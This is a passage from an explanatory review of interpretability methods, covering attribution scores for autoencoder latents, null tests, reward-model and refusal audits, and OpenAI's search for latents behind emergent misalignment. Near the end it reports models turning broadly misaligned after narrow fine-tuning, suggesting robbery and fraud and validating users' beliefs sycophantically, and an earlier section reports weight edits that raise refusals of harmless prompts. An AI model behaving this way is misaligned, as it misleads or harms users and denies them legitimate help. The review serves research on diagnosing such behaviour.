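| Neural network | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Neural network | Size of weights | −0.01 | – |

The 0.26, the 0.41 and both values of 0.28 remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Xie and Al-Moubayed count four surviving tests for the linear probe, but three of them are the same number under different names. With 116 latents, the 95 percent interval for the 0.26 runs from roughly 0.08 to 0.42, so the association is probably real but too weak to rank latents by. Smaller samples are too unreliable for this purpose, and in their first random draw of 20 latents, the correlation that was 0.26 in the full set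 was −0.08.

Part of the 0.26 correlation may be an artifact of the test, because latents with large activations tend to get large scores and were also steered more strongly. The probe weight alone, which doesn't include the activation, had a correlation of only 0.10 with importance.

The failure on direction probably comes from how the scores were averaged. To get one score per latent, Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged its signed scores over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, this equals the latent's weight times the difference between its average activation on those sentences and its average activation on the 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same reviews, so the difference is sampling noise. If a latent has a weight of 0.5 and average activations of 1.1 on the 2,000 sentences and 1.2 on the background, its score is −0.05. With another background sample averaging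 1.0, its score is +0.05.

The sign of the averaged score is therefore nearly random, while the sign of the weight doesn't depend on the background. This is probably why the weight, the simplest of the scores, predicted direction best. The neural network should have much the same problem, because its scores are measured from the same background. Measuring activations from zero would have avoided the problem for the linear probe, so the result counts against a common default setting more than against Shapley values.

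### Latents that are switched off

SHAP also gives a separate score for each sentence. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared these local scores with the averaged ones on 100 sentences. For each sentence, they combined the 20 latents with the largest local scores and the 20 with the largest averaged scores, ablated each latent, and calculated the rank correlations:

| Probe | Latents included | Importance, local | Importance, averaged | Direction, local | Direction, averaged |
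|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Linear | Active only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network | All | 0.35 | −0.22 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Neural network | Active only | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

With all latents included, the local scores ranked importance better on each of the 100 sentences. But ablating an inactive latent changes nothing, and on average only about 23 of the 116 latents are active in a sentence. Suppose two active latents have effects of 1 and 2 but local scores of 2 and 1, and two inactive latents have effects and scores of 0. The rank correlation between scores and effects is 0.78 across all four latents, even though it is −1 for the two active ones, which the scores put in the wrong order.

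This is the *activity confound*. Once Xie and Al-Moubayed excluded inactive latents, the local scores lost their advantage with the linear probe and did clearly worse with the neural network. An evaluator doesn't need an attribution method to identify active latents. Under a milder control that kept every latent and adjusted for its activation strength, the local scores still had a correlation of 0.18 or 0.15 with importance, so they contain a little information beyond activity.

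The local scores kept their advantage on direction, which Xie and Al-Moubayed treat as one of their two solid findings. This finding is less solid than its p-values (below 10⁻¹⁴) suggest, because the averaged scores already had unreliable signs and all 100 sentences shared one background. The p-values show that the advantage is consistent across sentences, but its size could change considerably with another background.

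Latents with high attribution scores can have much larger causal effects than other active latents. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) steered latents in an image model and measured the response of a target latent that summarises the whole image. The latents with the highest scores moved the target by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for randomly chosen active latents and 0.01 for those with the lowest scores. The top group received interventions about four times as large as the random active group did, but its effect relative to intervention size was still about ten times as large. These group averages support using attribution scores to shortlist latents, but they don't show that the scores rank the shortlisted latents correctly.

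### Planting a known answer

A weak correlation can mean that the scores are bad or that the experiment is too insensitive to detect good ones. To distinguish these explanations, Xie and Al-Moubayed made pairs of sentences that differed in a known way. They deleted the only sentiment word from some sentences and added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to other, neutral sentences. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction for 77 percent of deletions and 70 percent of insertions, so the outcome measure was usable but noisy.

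Latents whose activation changed within a pair counted as right answers, and randomly chosen latents counted as wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. SHAP reached 0.792 for inserted sentiment but only 0.520 for deleted sentiment. The local scores' correlation with ablation effects also fell, from 0.54 for insertions to 0.25 for deletions.

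Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents, and conclude that attribution detects an influence's presence better than its absence. Their experimental design allows two simpler explanations. The inserted clause comes at the end of the sentence, next to the token where they read the activations, while a deleted word could have been anywhere. Also, if they scored the edited sentence, as they did when comparing scores with ablations, a latent that had responded to the deleted word was inactive, like thousands of others.

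Even the 0.792 should be read with caution, because the averaged scores reached it too. Those scores are the same for every sentence, so they can't locate a change in a particular one. They must have benefited from some latents being generally more prone to change.

The study covers one task and one autoencoder, on one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Its most serious limit is that the scores explain a probe's prediction of a review's label, while the interventions measure GPT-2's choice between two words. SHAP could therefore describe the probe perfectly and still fail to predict what the interventions do. Guo and colleagues showed that recorded activity cannot determine what an edit will do. A probe can also miss effects at token positions it doesn't read, and Xie and Al-Moubayed's probes read only the last token. When Xie and Al-Moubayed steered at every position instead, SHAP's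 correlation with importance for the neural network fell from 0.28 to 0.21.

### Does the method find structure where there is none?

Shuffling the scores among latents would give correlations near zero, but a method might give higher correlations even on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing for this. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond.

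The proposed test repeats the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights:

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, so the test need not take many runs.

*The Dead Salmons* compared sentiment probes on BERT with probes on 100 random versions of the model, using 1,000 film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions, although the gap grew in later layers. Random layers still turn different words into different activations, so a probe can learn to recognise "awful" in an untrained network. The accuracy of these probes therefore can't show that BERT processes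 sentiment, though it may well do so. Probes for parts of speech did beat those on the random networks, but only in the middle layers.

*The Dead Salmons* suggests testing an attribution method using the correlation between its scores and intervention effects as the test statistic. Xie and Al-Moubayed report no such test. If large activations produce both large scores and large effects in any network, a randomised GPT-2 might also give a correlation of 0.26, and the correlation would then have nothing to do with sentiment.

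The idea is older than language-model interpretability. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared explanations of a normally trained image classifier with explanations of one trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. An explanation that looks the same for both can't depend on what the normally trained classifier learned about the images.

Interventions can also fail a null test. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values. On a benchmark of targeted edits to a model's knowledge, these scored 0.73, and fully trained ones scored 0.72. Successful steering therefore shows that a latent's direction can be used to control the model, but it is little evidence that the autoencoder has found one of the model's own concepts.

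Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, even though they accounted for about 71 percent of the variance. The fourth found 43 percent. Nearly all the directions they found were common ones. This is discouraging for an evaluator looking for the source of a rare behaviour, because no attribution score can rank a latent that the autoencoder never learned.

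### Perfect matches that never fire

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested latents that do match true features. A tiny network had to store 32 artificial features in 8 activations, and it kept 22. Bal trained two autoencoders on this network, a good one and a deliberately degraded one, and matched each stored feature to the latent whose direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to it. A similarity of 0.90 or more counted as a recovery. For each match, Bal ablated the latent with only that feature present, and separately steered the latent with the feature absent.

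In the first run, the matched latent never fired for 17 of 22 features in the degraded autoencoder and 2 of 22 in the good one. In the abstract, Bal describes the 17 (77 percent) as features that had passed the 0.90 standard, but the count covers all 22 matches, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. The relevant figures come from a more carefully controlled rerun, in which the matched latent never fired for 3 of 18 recovered features (17 percent) in the degraded autoencoder and 2 of 22 (9 percent) in the good one. These results come from a toy network and very few training runs, so the rates don't carry over to language models.

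Both failures in the good autoencoder were matches with similarities above 0.999. The network had stored features 1 and 8 as opposite ends of a single direction, and the autoencoder learned one latent for both. A latent's activation can't go below zero, so this one fired for feature 1 but never for feature 8, and ablating it had no effect on feature 8. But when Bal steered the latent in the negative direction, feature 8's output rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs.

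An ablation would therefore suggest that this latent plays no role in feature 8, while a steering test would suggest that it is the feature's main control. Both measurements are correct. An evaluator who wants to monitor a behaviour can first check whether the latent fires when the behaviour occurs. This check takes one forward pass per prompt and would have identified all of Bal's inert matches before any ablation.

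Bal also tried the audit on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts defined by hand-written prompts. Only 7 concepts had a matching latent, even at a lower standard of 0.50, and one of those 7 latents never fired. With so small a sample, the true rate of matched latents that never fire could be anywhere from under 1 percent to almost 60 percent. The matching also looked doubtful, because a single latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

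## Two audits of safety behaviour with opposite results: reward models and refusal

Most of the experiments so far used harmless tasks, such as recalling a capital city or judging a film review. In 2026, two audits tested attribution scores on models and behaviours that matter for safety. The April audit concluded that attribution does not predict causal importance, while the July audit concluded that attribution-based selection is causally faithful. They used different scores, interventions and standards of success, so their conclusions don't necessarily contradict each other.

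### How a reward model scores an answer

Developers train language models partly with a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers to prompts. They train the reward model on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. *RATE*, a method for measuring what reward models respond to, describes them as proxies for human preferences. If a reward model gives flattering answers high scores, the language model learns to flatter.

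Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined two open reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Both derive from Llama models with 32 layers, and each layer has an attention block and an MLP, which makes 64 components. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, and the model computes the score from the stream's final value h at the answer's last token:

score = w · h + b

Here w is a learned list of weights and b is a constant. Since h is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the 64 outputs, the score splits into separate terms:

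score = w · embedding + Σ w · outputᵢ + b

The term w · outputᵢ is a component's *direct contribution*, the amount the score would fall if a researcher removed that output and held all other components' outputs fixed. (The formula leaves out a final rescaling step, which Nadaf treats as part of w.) On one GPU, computing every direct contribution takes about 10 seconds per pair of answers, while patching all 64 components takes about 30 minutes.

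### Direct contribution and necessity

A component can be essential even if it adds little to the score directly. Suppose an early component A adds 0.1, and a later component B uses A's output and adds 5. A third component, C, also uses A's output, but adds 4.5 only when B adds nothing.

| Component | Direct contribution | Fall in score after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| B | 5.0 | 0.5 |
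| C | 0 | 0 |

B has the largest direct contribution, but C replaces most of it when B is gone. Nothing can replace A, because B and C both depend on it.

Researchers had seen similar behaviour in ordinary language models. When researchers ablated a layer of attention heads in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a later layer often appeared to take over, so direct contributions and ablation effects were much less correlated than one would naively expect. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) patched the 45 components of Chinchilla with the largest direct effects on multiple-choice answers. Their total effects followed the direct effects "only somewhat", and the two components with the largest direct effects had much lower total effects. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Rushing and Nanda traced part of this self-repair to a rescaling step called LayerNorm.

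### Three pairs of answers

Nadaf took the first pair of answers in each of three categories of RewardBench, a collection of preferred and rejected answers. For each component, he patched its output on the rejected answer into the run on the preferred answer and measured how much the score changed. To test whether attribution could substitute for patching, he then calculated the rank correlation between the absolute direct contributions and the absolute patching effects.

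| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (p = 0.0002) | −0.282 (p = 0.024) |
| Correctness | −0.255 (p = 0.042) | 0.125 (p = 0.325) |
| Safety | −0.067 (p = 0.598) | 0.075 (p = 0.556) |

On the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last three MLPs had the largest direct contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but patching them had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention block (6.09). Nadaf's explanation, which resembles the invented example, is that late layers write directly to the score but parallel routes compensate when one is missing, while early layers supply information that all later layers need.

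This is plausible for the early layers, but it can't explain the result for the last MLP, because no layer comes after it to compensate. If a patch changes this MLP's output at the last token, the score should change by the difference between the MLP's contributions to the two answers, apart from the final rescaling. An effect near zero suggests that the two contributions were almost equal or that the patch never reached the last token. The patch could miss the last token because Nadaf's library copies activations position by position and stops where the shorter text ends. If the rejected answer is shorter, the preferred answer's last token keeps its own activations, and patching the last MLP cannot change the score.

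Copying by position also mixes unrelated words. If one answer begins "Take two tablets" and the other "Never take more", the patch inserts an early layer's output for "Never" at the position where the model read "Take". The effect of 30.31 is almost five times the average score difference of 6.4 between preferred and rejected helpfulness answers, so the patch probably did more than transfer whatever made the rejected answer worse.

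The design also uses very little data. The p-values treat the 64 components as a sample, so they don't measure how much the correlation would vary between pairs of answers. Nadaf acknowledges this limitation but considers the overall conclusion robust across six combinations of model and category. Yet two of the six correlations are positive, and only the one for helpfulness in Skywork remains significant after a standard correction for six tests. The download page for *reward-lens* describes the correlations as "negative to zero, never positive", which is true only of the two models' averages, −0.256 and −0.027.

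The contributions for ArmoRM are approximate because Nadaf used the plain average of the 19 directions as w, whereas the model combines its 19 scores with weights that depend on the prompt.

The audit shows that a large direct contribution doesn't guarantee a large patching effect, since one clear counterexample is enough. It cannot show what correlation is typical, even for these two models. It also doesn't test gradient attribution, although Nadaf's phrase "linear attribution" could easily include it. At the reported speed, patching 20 pairs would take about 10 hours and would show whether the negative correlations are typical.

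Another experiment in the same paper shows where a direct score can work. Nadaf steered Skywork along six directions, for traits such as agreement and hedging, apparently at the last layer (the library's default), where no later layers could change the result. Ranking the directions by their alignment with w gave the same order as ranking them by their steering effect. Alignment ranged from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement, and the effects ranged from 0.711 to 1.002 points per unit of steering.

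### Removing the rows that matter least

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) changed models' weights instead of their activations. A layer multiplies its input by tables of weights, and each *row* of a table produces one number in the output. Setting a row to zero makes that number zero on every prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has nearly 1.4 million such rows.

Eswar and colleagues ranked the rows with seven scores. Two came from attribution methods. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a path, and *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it. A third score averaged the two methods' rankings. The other four were the average size of a row's weights, the average size of its output, Wanda (which multiplies the weights by the typical size of their inputs), and random numbers.

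They then zeroed the lowest-ranked 30 percent of rows and measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of plausible candidates the model has for each next token. If the scores are good, zeroing these rows should do little damage to the model.

| Score | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 548,000 | 102,000 | 762,000 | 7.2 million | 3.2 billion |
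| Weight size | 364,000 | 48,000 | 1.1 million | 7.4 million | 317,000 |
| Wanda | 359,000 | 347,000 | 360,000 | 19.5 million | 907,000 |
| Output size | 94,000 | 90,000 | 140,000 | 66,000 | 188 million |
| LRP | 288 | 599 | 830 | 724 | 514 |
| Integrated gradients | 603 | 993 | 98 | 229 | 135 |
| Both combined | 149 | 120 | 66 | 187 | 141 |

Attribution clearly did better in all five models, but none of these models still works well. The unmodified Llama 8B has a perplexity of 10.6 and averages 67 percent on eight standard tests. After losing 30 percent of its rows, it averaged 38 percent with rows chosen by integrated gradients, 29 percent with LRP and 32 percent with random rows. LRP therefore had no advantage on the tests, despite its very large advantage in perplexity. The results at 10 percent of rows are more useful, with integrated gradients and the combined score both leaving the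 model at about 58 percent.

The audit also shows a risk in the common practice of trusting a score because it gives the same ranking when recomputed on different data. Output size was a more stable score than LRP but a far worse guide to what the model could lose. On Llama 8B, the rankings from 8 and from 128 texts had a rank correlation of 0.994 for output size and 0.913 for LRP.

### Making a model refuse

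In the second part of the audit, Eswar and colleagues tried to make models refuse harmful requests. They compared the logits of tokens that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", with those of tokens that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They then used LRP and integrated gradients to estimate how each row affected this difference.

They ran this on 64 harmful prompts and 64 similar harmless ones and kept only the contributions towards compliance. For each set of prompts, they converted these contributions into percentile ranks within the layer, and computed

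S = (rank on harmful prompts) − (rank on harmless prompts) − λ · (rank for ordinary text)

The last term protects rows that the model needs for general writing by lowering their scores, and λ sets how strongly. If λ is 0.5, a row with ranks of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.40 scores 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45. A row that promotes compliance on every prompt, with ranks of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, scores −0.15. Zeroing the rows with the highest S should make the model refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

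To check whether the choice of rows mattered, Eswar and colleagues also zeroed random rows, taking the same number from each layer. They ran this control for LRP on Llama-3.1-8B, with three random draws per category. The last column of the table gives the LRP-edited model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The unmodified model solves 51 percent of them.

| Harm category | Rows zeroed (%) | Harmful prompts refused, LRP rows (%) | Harmful prompts refused, random rows (%) | Perplexity, LRP rows | Maths problems solved, LRP rows (%) |
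|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2 | 81 | 27 | 13 | 29 |
| Crime | 2 | 93 | 26 | 13 | 19 |
| Adult | 1 | 50 | 4 | 13 | 23 |
| Medical | 10 | 77 | 0.3 | 40 | 0 |
| Legal | 10 | 56 | 0.5 | 50 | 0 |

The edit worked best for hate and crime, though the unmodified model already refused 49 percent of the hate prompts, so the edit added about 32 points. For adult content, the edited model still answered half the harmful requests. The medical and legal edits raised refusals but left the model unable to solve maths problems and below chance on MMLU.

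Eswar and colleagues say this collapse happened because these categories require removing many rows. But with integrated gradients, removing only 1 percent of rows brought refusals to 58 percent for medical prompts and 54 percent for legal ones. Perplexity stayed at 13 in both cases, so the collapse depended partly on the method, although the edited models did lose most of their maths ability.

The random control is useful, but it differs from the LRP edit in two ways. LRP's rows were chosen because they promote compliance on harmful prompts and, through the last term of S, because the model doesn't need them for ordinary text. The random rows were chosen without either criterion. In a separate test, zeroing a random 2 percent of rows raised perplexity to 32, compared with 13 for LRP's 2 percent. Some of LRP's advantage may therefore come from leaving the model able to write a coherent refusal.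 A fairer control would choose randomly among rows that matter as little for ordinary text as LRP's do.

The refusals were also less selective than they first appeared. With LRP, the edited models refused at most 4 percent of the matched harmless prompts. But on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, attribution-based edits raised refusals from about 30 percent to between 57 and 88 percent.

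Eswar and colleagues rely on another test, SorryBench, to argue that the models learned more than the opening words of a refusal. On SorryBench, the attribution-based edits produced refusal rates of 76 to 98 percent on hate and crime. But zeroing random rows produced 78 percent on hate and 84 percent on crime, so the test provides little evidence that choosing rows by attribution made a difference.

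### Producing refusal and normally causing it

Suppose a model refuses whenever its signals for refusing add up to more than its signals for answering. On one harmful prompt, the totals are 3 for refusing and 4 for answering, so the model answers. If a researcher zeroes rows that supply 2 of the 4, the model refuses. On another prompt, the totals are 6 and 4, and the model refuses without any edit. Zeroing the rows makes the model refuse the first prompt, but the rows did not cause its refusal of the second, because they added to the total for answering.

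The rows in the audit were of this kind, because the formula for S selects rows that promote compliance. With all of these rows in place, the unmodified Llama refused nearly half the hate prompts. To find what causes those refusals, a researcher would have to ablate rows that promote refusal and see whether the refusals stop. Eswar and colleagues accidentally came closer to this test when they chose rows by output size, one of the weaker scores. Refusals of hate prompts fell from 49 to 12 percent, which suggests that some of those rows support refusal. However, the edited model also solved far fewer maths problems, so general damage may have contributed to the drop.

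In the invented example, any rows that supply more than 1 of the 4 points will tip the first prompt towards refusal, so two methods can choose different rows and both succeed. In the audit, the top 1 percent of rows for LRP and for integrated gradients were mostly different. The two lists had a Jaccard overlap of 3 to 6 percent, which is the number of rows on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For lists of equal length, this means that about 6 to 11 percent of each list is shared, not 3 to 6 rows in every 100, as Eswar and colleagues interpret it.

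Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, but their results can be explained without backup components like C in the earlier example. If answering a harmful request depends on an early step followed by a late one, removing either step also prevents the answer. This explanation fits Llama-3.1-8B, where 44 percent of LRP's top rows for hate were in the last third of the layers and 40 percent of integrated gradients' top rows were in the first third. It fits Qwen3-8B less well, because both methods selected rows mainly from early layers.

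The better method also depended on the model. Integrated gradients produced more refusals in nine of ten comparisons on the two smaller Llama models, sometimes by a wide margin (81 percent versus 41 percent for adult content on the smallest). On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the two methods were about equally successful. An evaluator who chose a method by testing the smaller Llamas could not rely on that choice even for a larger Llama model.

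Two other papers give further reason not to treat a successful edit as proof of where a behaviour is located. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at a given set of locations and found that optimal edits at random locations can change behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. Random rows did much worse in the refusal audit, but Eswar and colleagues could only set them to zero, while Wang and Veitch could optimise the edit at each location. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) adds that a successful edit does not show that the edited component was necessary, or even that it was the best one to edit.

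Eswar and colleagues accept this limit. They call a score faithful if the chosen rows are sufficient to produce the effect and random rows in the same layers are not. They don't claim that the rows are necessary or unique. Sufficiency is enough for someone who wants to make a model refuse more often, but an evaluator who wants to know why a model behaves dangerously needs evidence about the unmodified model.

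### Why the results differ

| | Reward-model audit | Refusal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Direct contribution, excluding effects through later layers | LRP and integrated gradients, which include effects through later layers |
| Intervention | Patch one attention block or MLP at a time | Zero thousands of rows together |
| Standard of success | Scores and effects rank all 64 components similarly | The chosen rows produce the intended change, and random rows don't |

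The type of score probably explains most of the disagreement. Direct contributions leave out the main way early layers affect the output, so they almost inevitably underrate those layers. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, direct contributions would have failed even under a looser standard of success, because patching the three highest-scoring components had almost no effect. The refusal audit provides direct evidence that the score matters. Eswar and colleagues changed only the score, keeping the intervention and the standard fixed, and found that attribution succeeded where weight size and output size failed. However, they did not test direct contributions.

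Scores that include later layers can still fail the stricter test. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared one such score with patching on all 1,024 attention heads of a Llama model and found a rank correlation of only 0.39. The paper attributes this to about 900 heads with effects so small that noise can easily change their order. Gradient attribution also failed the stricter test on one of the two robot models Wulff and Cangelosi tested.

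The refusal audit's success is weaker evidence than it seems because the audit used a looser standard. Eswar and colleagues did not measure the effects of individual rows, so their scores might have picked a useful set of rows but ranked them badly. They could check this by zeroing a random sample of rows one at a time. Nadaf could test the other explanation with little extra work by computing gradient attributions for the three pairs of answers he has already patched in each model.

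## Attribution as a first filter: OpenAI's search for the causes of misaligned answers

Even an inaccurate attribution score can help evaluators decide which interventions to run. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing of OpenAI (December 2025) used gradients to score about two million latents, steered the model with the top 100, and graded the resulting answers. This steering test measures behaviour directly, but it covers only a tiny fraction of the latents.

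### Emergent misalignment and the earlier search

A model trained on one narrow kind of bad data sometimes starts to behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues discovered it in models trained to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o after training on bad advice in a single field. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

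Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the model before and after this training. They recorded the average activation of 2.1 million latents on 44 prompts that tend to draw misaligned answers, and ranked the latents by how much their activation had risen. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 at one fixed strength. For the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths and used the highest that left at most 10 percent of answers incoherent. They kept the ten strongest of these latents. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally dubious characters.

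The toxic persona latent ranked 10th by activation increase. The other nine latents ranked 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd, so a search of only the top 100 would have missed six of the ten. Wang and colleagues could not have found any latent ranked below 1,000.

Their ranking also left out latents whose activation had fallen, and so missed the one that best re-aligned the models. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, another post from December 2025, Dupre la Tour steered with the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most. The best was the one that had fallen furthest. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 percent in all the misaligned models, with under 1 percent of answers incoherent. This latent is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and he interprets it as part of the model's normal helpful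 persona.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing give two reasons for replacing activation differences as the filter. The latents that change most in training may not cause the behaviour, so the filter may discard the causes before anyone steers with them. The method also needs two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves, and an evaluator may have just one model.

Later work supports the first reason. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the two-model search on four open models. Among the latents that had changed most, they chose 126 by reading descriptions of what activates each one, looking for themes such as jailbreaks and deception. Steering with 25 of these made an aligned model misaligned while it remained coherent. But a latent's rank by activation change did not correlate with how well it steered. (All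 the candidates were already near the top of the ranking, which tends to weaken such a correlation.)

Vetter and colleagues also found that a latent can become more active without producing the behaviour. They fine-tuned models on web documents that strongly activate the misalignment latents. The targeted latent became more active in 21 of 23 cases, yet training on human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned.

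### A score from paired answers

The new method needs only the misaligned model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing take a prompt to which the model sometimes gives a misaligned answer and sometimes an acceptable one, and sample one of each. For each answer, the loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. The model's activations at prompt token t are a_t, and a latent's direction is d. The dot product a_t · d measures how far the activations point in that direction.

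If the latent helps to cause the answer, replacing a_t · d with its average over many other prompts, ā · d, should make the answer less probable and so increase the loss:

ΔL = L(a_t · d replaced by ā · d) − L(a_t · d)

This is a mean ablation, and they estimate its effect by gradient attribution, with g_t as the gradient of the loss:

δ = −(g_t · d) × ((a_t − ā) · d)

For example, suppose a_t · d is 5, its average is 1, and the loss on the misaligned answer falls by 0.02 for each unit moved in the latent's direction. Then δ is 0.02 × 4 = 0.08, so ablation should reduce that answer's probability by about 8 percent. If the loss on the acceptable answer rises by 0.01 per unit, its δ is −0.04. The difference, 0.12, is the latent's score on this token. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the scores over the prompt's tokens and all the pairs, then rank the latents.

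Subtracting one answer's score from the other's removes what the answers have in common. For example, a latent for medical vocabulary might make both good and bad answers to a health question more probable, and its two scores would then largely cancel.

The subtraction also explains why the method needs gradients. A language model reads from left to right, so its activations on the prompt are the same whichever answer follows. The difference therefore simplifies to

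δ_bad − δ_good = ((a_t − ā) · d) × ((g_good − g_bad) · d)

Only the gradients differ between the answers. An association score calculated on the prompt alone would be the same for both.

As described, the method scores activity on the prompt, so it would miss a latent that becomes active only once the model has started to answer. It also uses the activations' projection onto the latent's direction instead of the latent's own activation, which makes it hard to separate latents with overlapping directions. If latent A contributes 4 units and the cosine similarity between A's direction and B's is 0.5, the projection onto B's direction is 2 even when B is inactive, so B can get a high score because of A's contribution. Like other gradient attributions, the estimate is also wrong where the slope changes between the current value and the average.

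### Two kinds of misaligned answer

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. Using 35 pairs of answers, they selected the 100 latents with the largest differences in attribution. Many were obviously connected to misalignment, judging by the words closest to their directions, such as "murdering", "fraudulent", "hacker" and "immoral".

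To test each latent, the researchers steered the misaligned model against the latent's direction to see whether it became less misaligned, and steered a separate, aligned model along that direction to see whether it became more misaligned. GPT-5, another OpenAI model, graded the answers. For comparison, they ran the same tests on the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the two models. The attribution list contained more latents that could steer the models in either direction, and its latents had a larger average effect.

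In the second case, a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, which OpenAI's researchers call undesirable validation. Using 148 pairs of answers, they again found more effective latents with attribution than with activation difference, with a larger average effect in both directions.

The same latent ranked first by attribution in both cases. Of the latents tested, it also had the strongest effect in steering the aligned models towards bad behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53 percent (presumably percentage points, since the aligned model had shown no misalignment) and undesirable validation by 40 percent. The latent activates on emotionally charged political argument, and the words closest to its direction include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Steering with it makes the model write aggressive text, often with violent rhetoric, so the researchers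 call it the "provocative" latent.

These results are good evidence that attribution picks better candidates than activation difference. The advantage appeared for two behaviours and in both steering directions, measured by grading the model's answers. Some of it may come from labels rather than gradients, because the attribution score uses examples that a grader has already sorted into good and bad answers, whereas activation difference compares two models without those labels. A closer comparison would use the same sorted answers to calculate a difference in activation on the answers' own tokens. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation difference to do even worse after broader training, which changes more latents at once, but neither of their cases tests this.

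The steering test was essential because a search over two million latents will always produce some high scores by luck. Even if no latent had any effect and the scores were only normally distributed noise, the top 100 would all be at least 3.9 standard errors above zero. Without the test, an evaluator could not tell from such scores alone whether any of the latents had an effect.

### A score for ablation and a test by steering

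The attribution score estimates the effect of returning a latent to its average level. The first-order effect of steering depends on the slope and the chosen strength, and not on how active the latent was. The two can rank latents differently, as in this invented example for a misaligned answer:

| Latent | Activity above average | Change in loss per unit | Attribution score | Predicted change in loss after steering by 10 units |
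|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −0.02 | 0.08 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.025 | −0.5 |

Latent A contributes more to the answer the model gave, but steering with B would do more to encourage such answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing make the same distinction. They recommend attribution for finding what caused an answer, and the gradient alone for finding what could best steer the model towards it. Latents chosen by the gradient alone would therefore have been a natural comparison in their steering test. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) defines a "steering attribution", which multiplies each latent's response to the steering strength by the output's response to that latent. At one layer, these products add up to the first-order effect of steering, apart from the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

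Steering can even push a correctly scored latent in the wrong direction. For example, a protective latent, like the one for the helpful persona, might have an average of 3 but drop to 1 in the misaligned model. If the loss on the misaligned answer rises by 0.03 per unit, the score is −0.03 × (1 − 3) = 0.06. The score is positive because returning the latent to its average would make the misaligned answer less probable. But Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered the misaligned model *against* the direction of each selected latent, which would push this one further below its average and make the model more misaligned. The test would then count the latent as a failure even though its score was correct.

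The OpenAI researchers could check the score directly by running the mean ablations whose effects it predicts. For 100 latents and 35 pairs of answers, that takes 7,000 forward passes and doesn't require sampling or grading new answers. Steering would still be the better test of what an evaluator can do with a latent.

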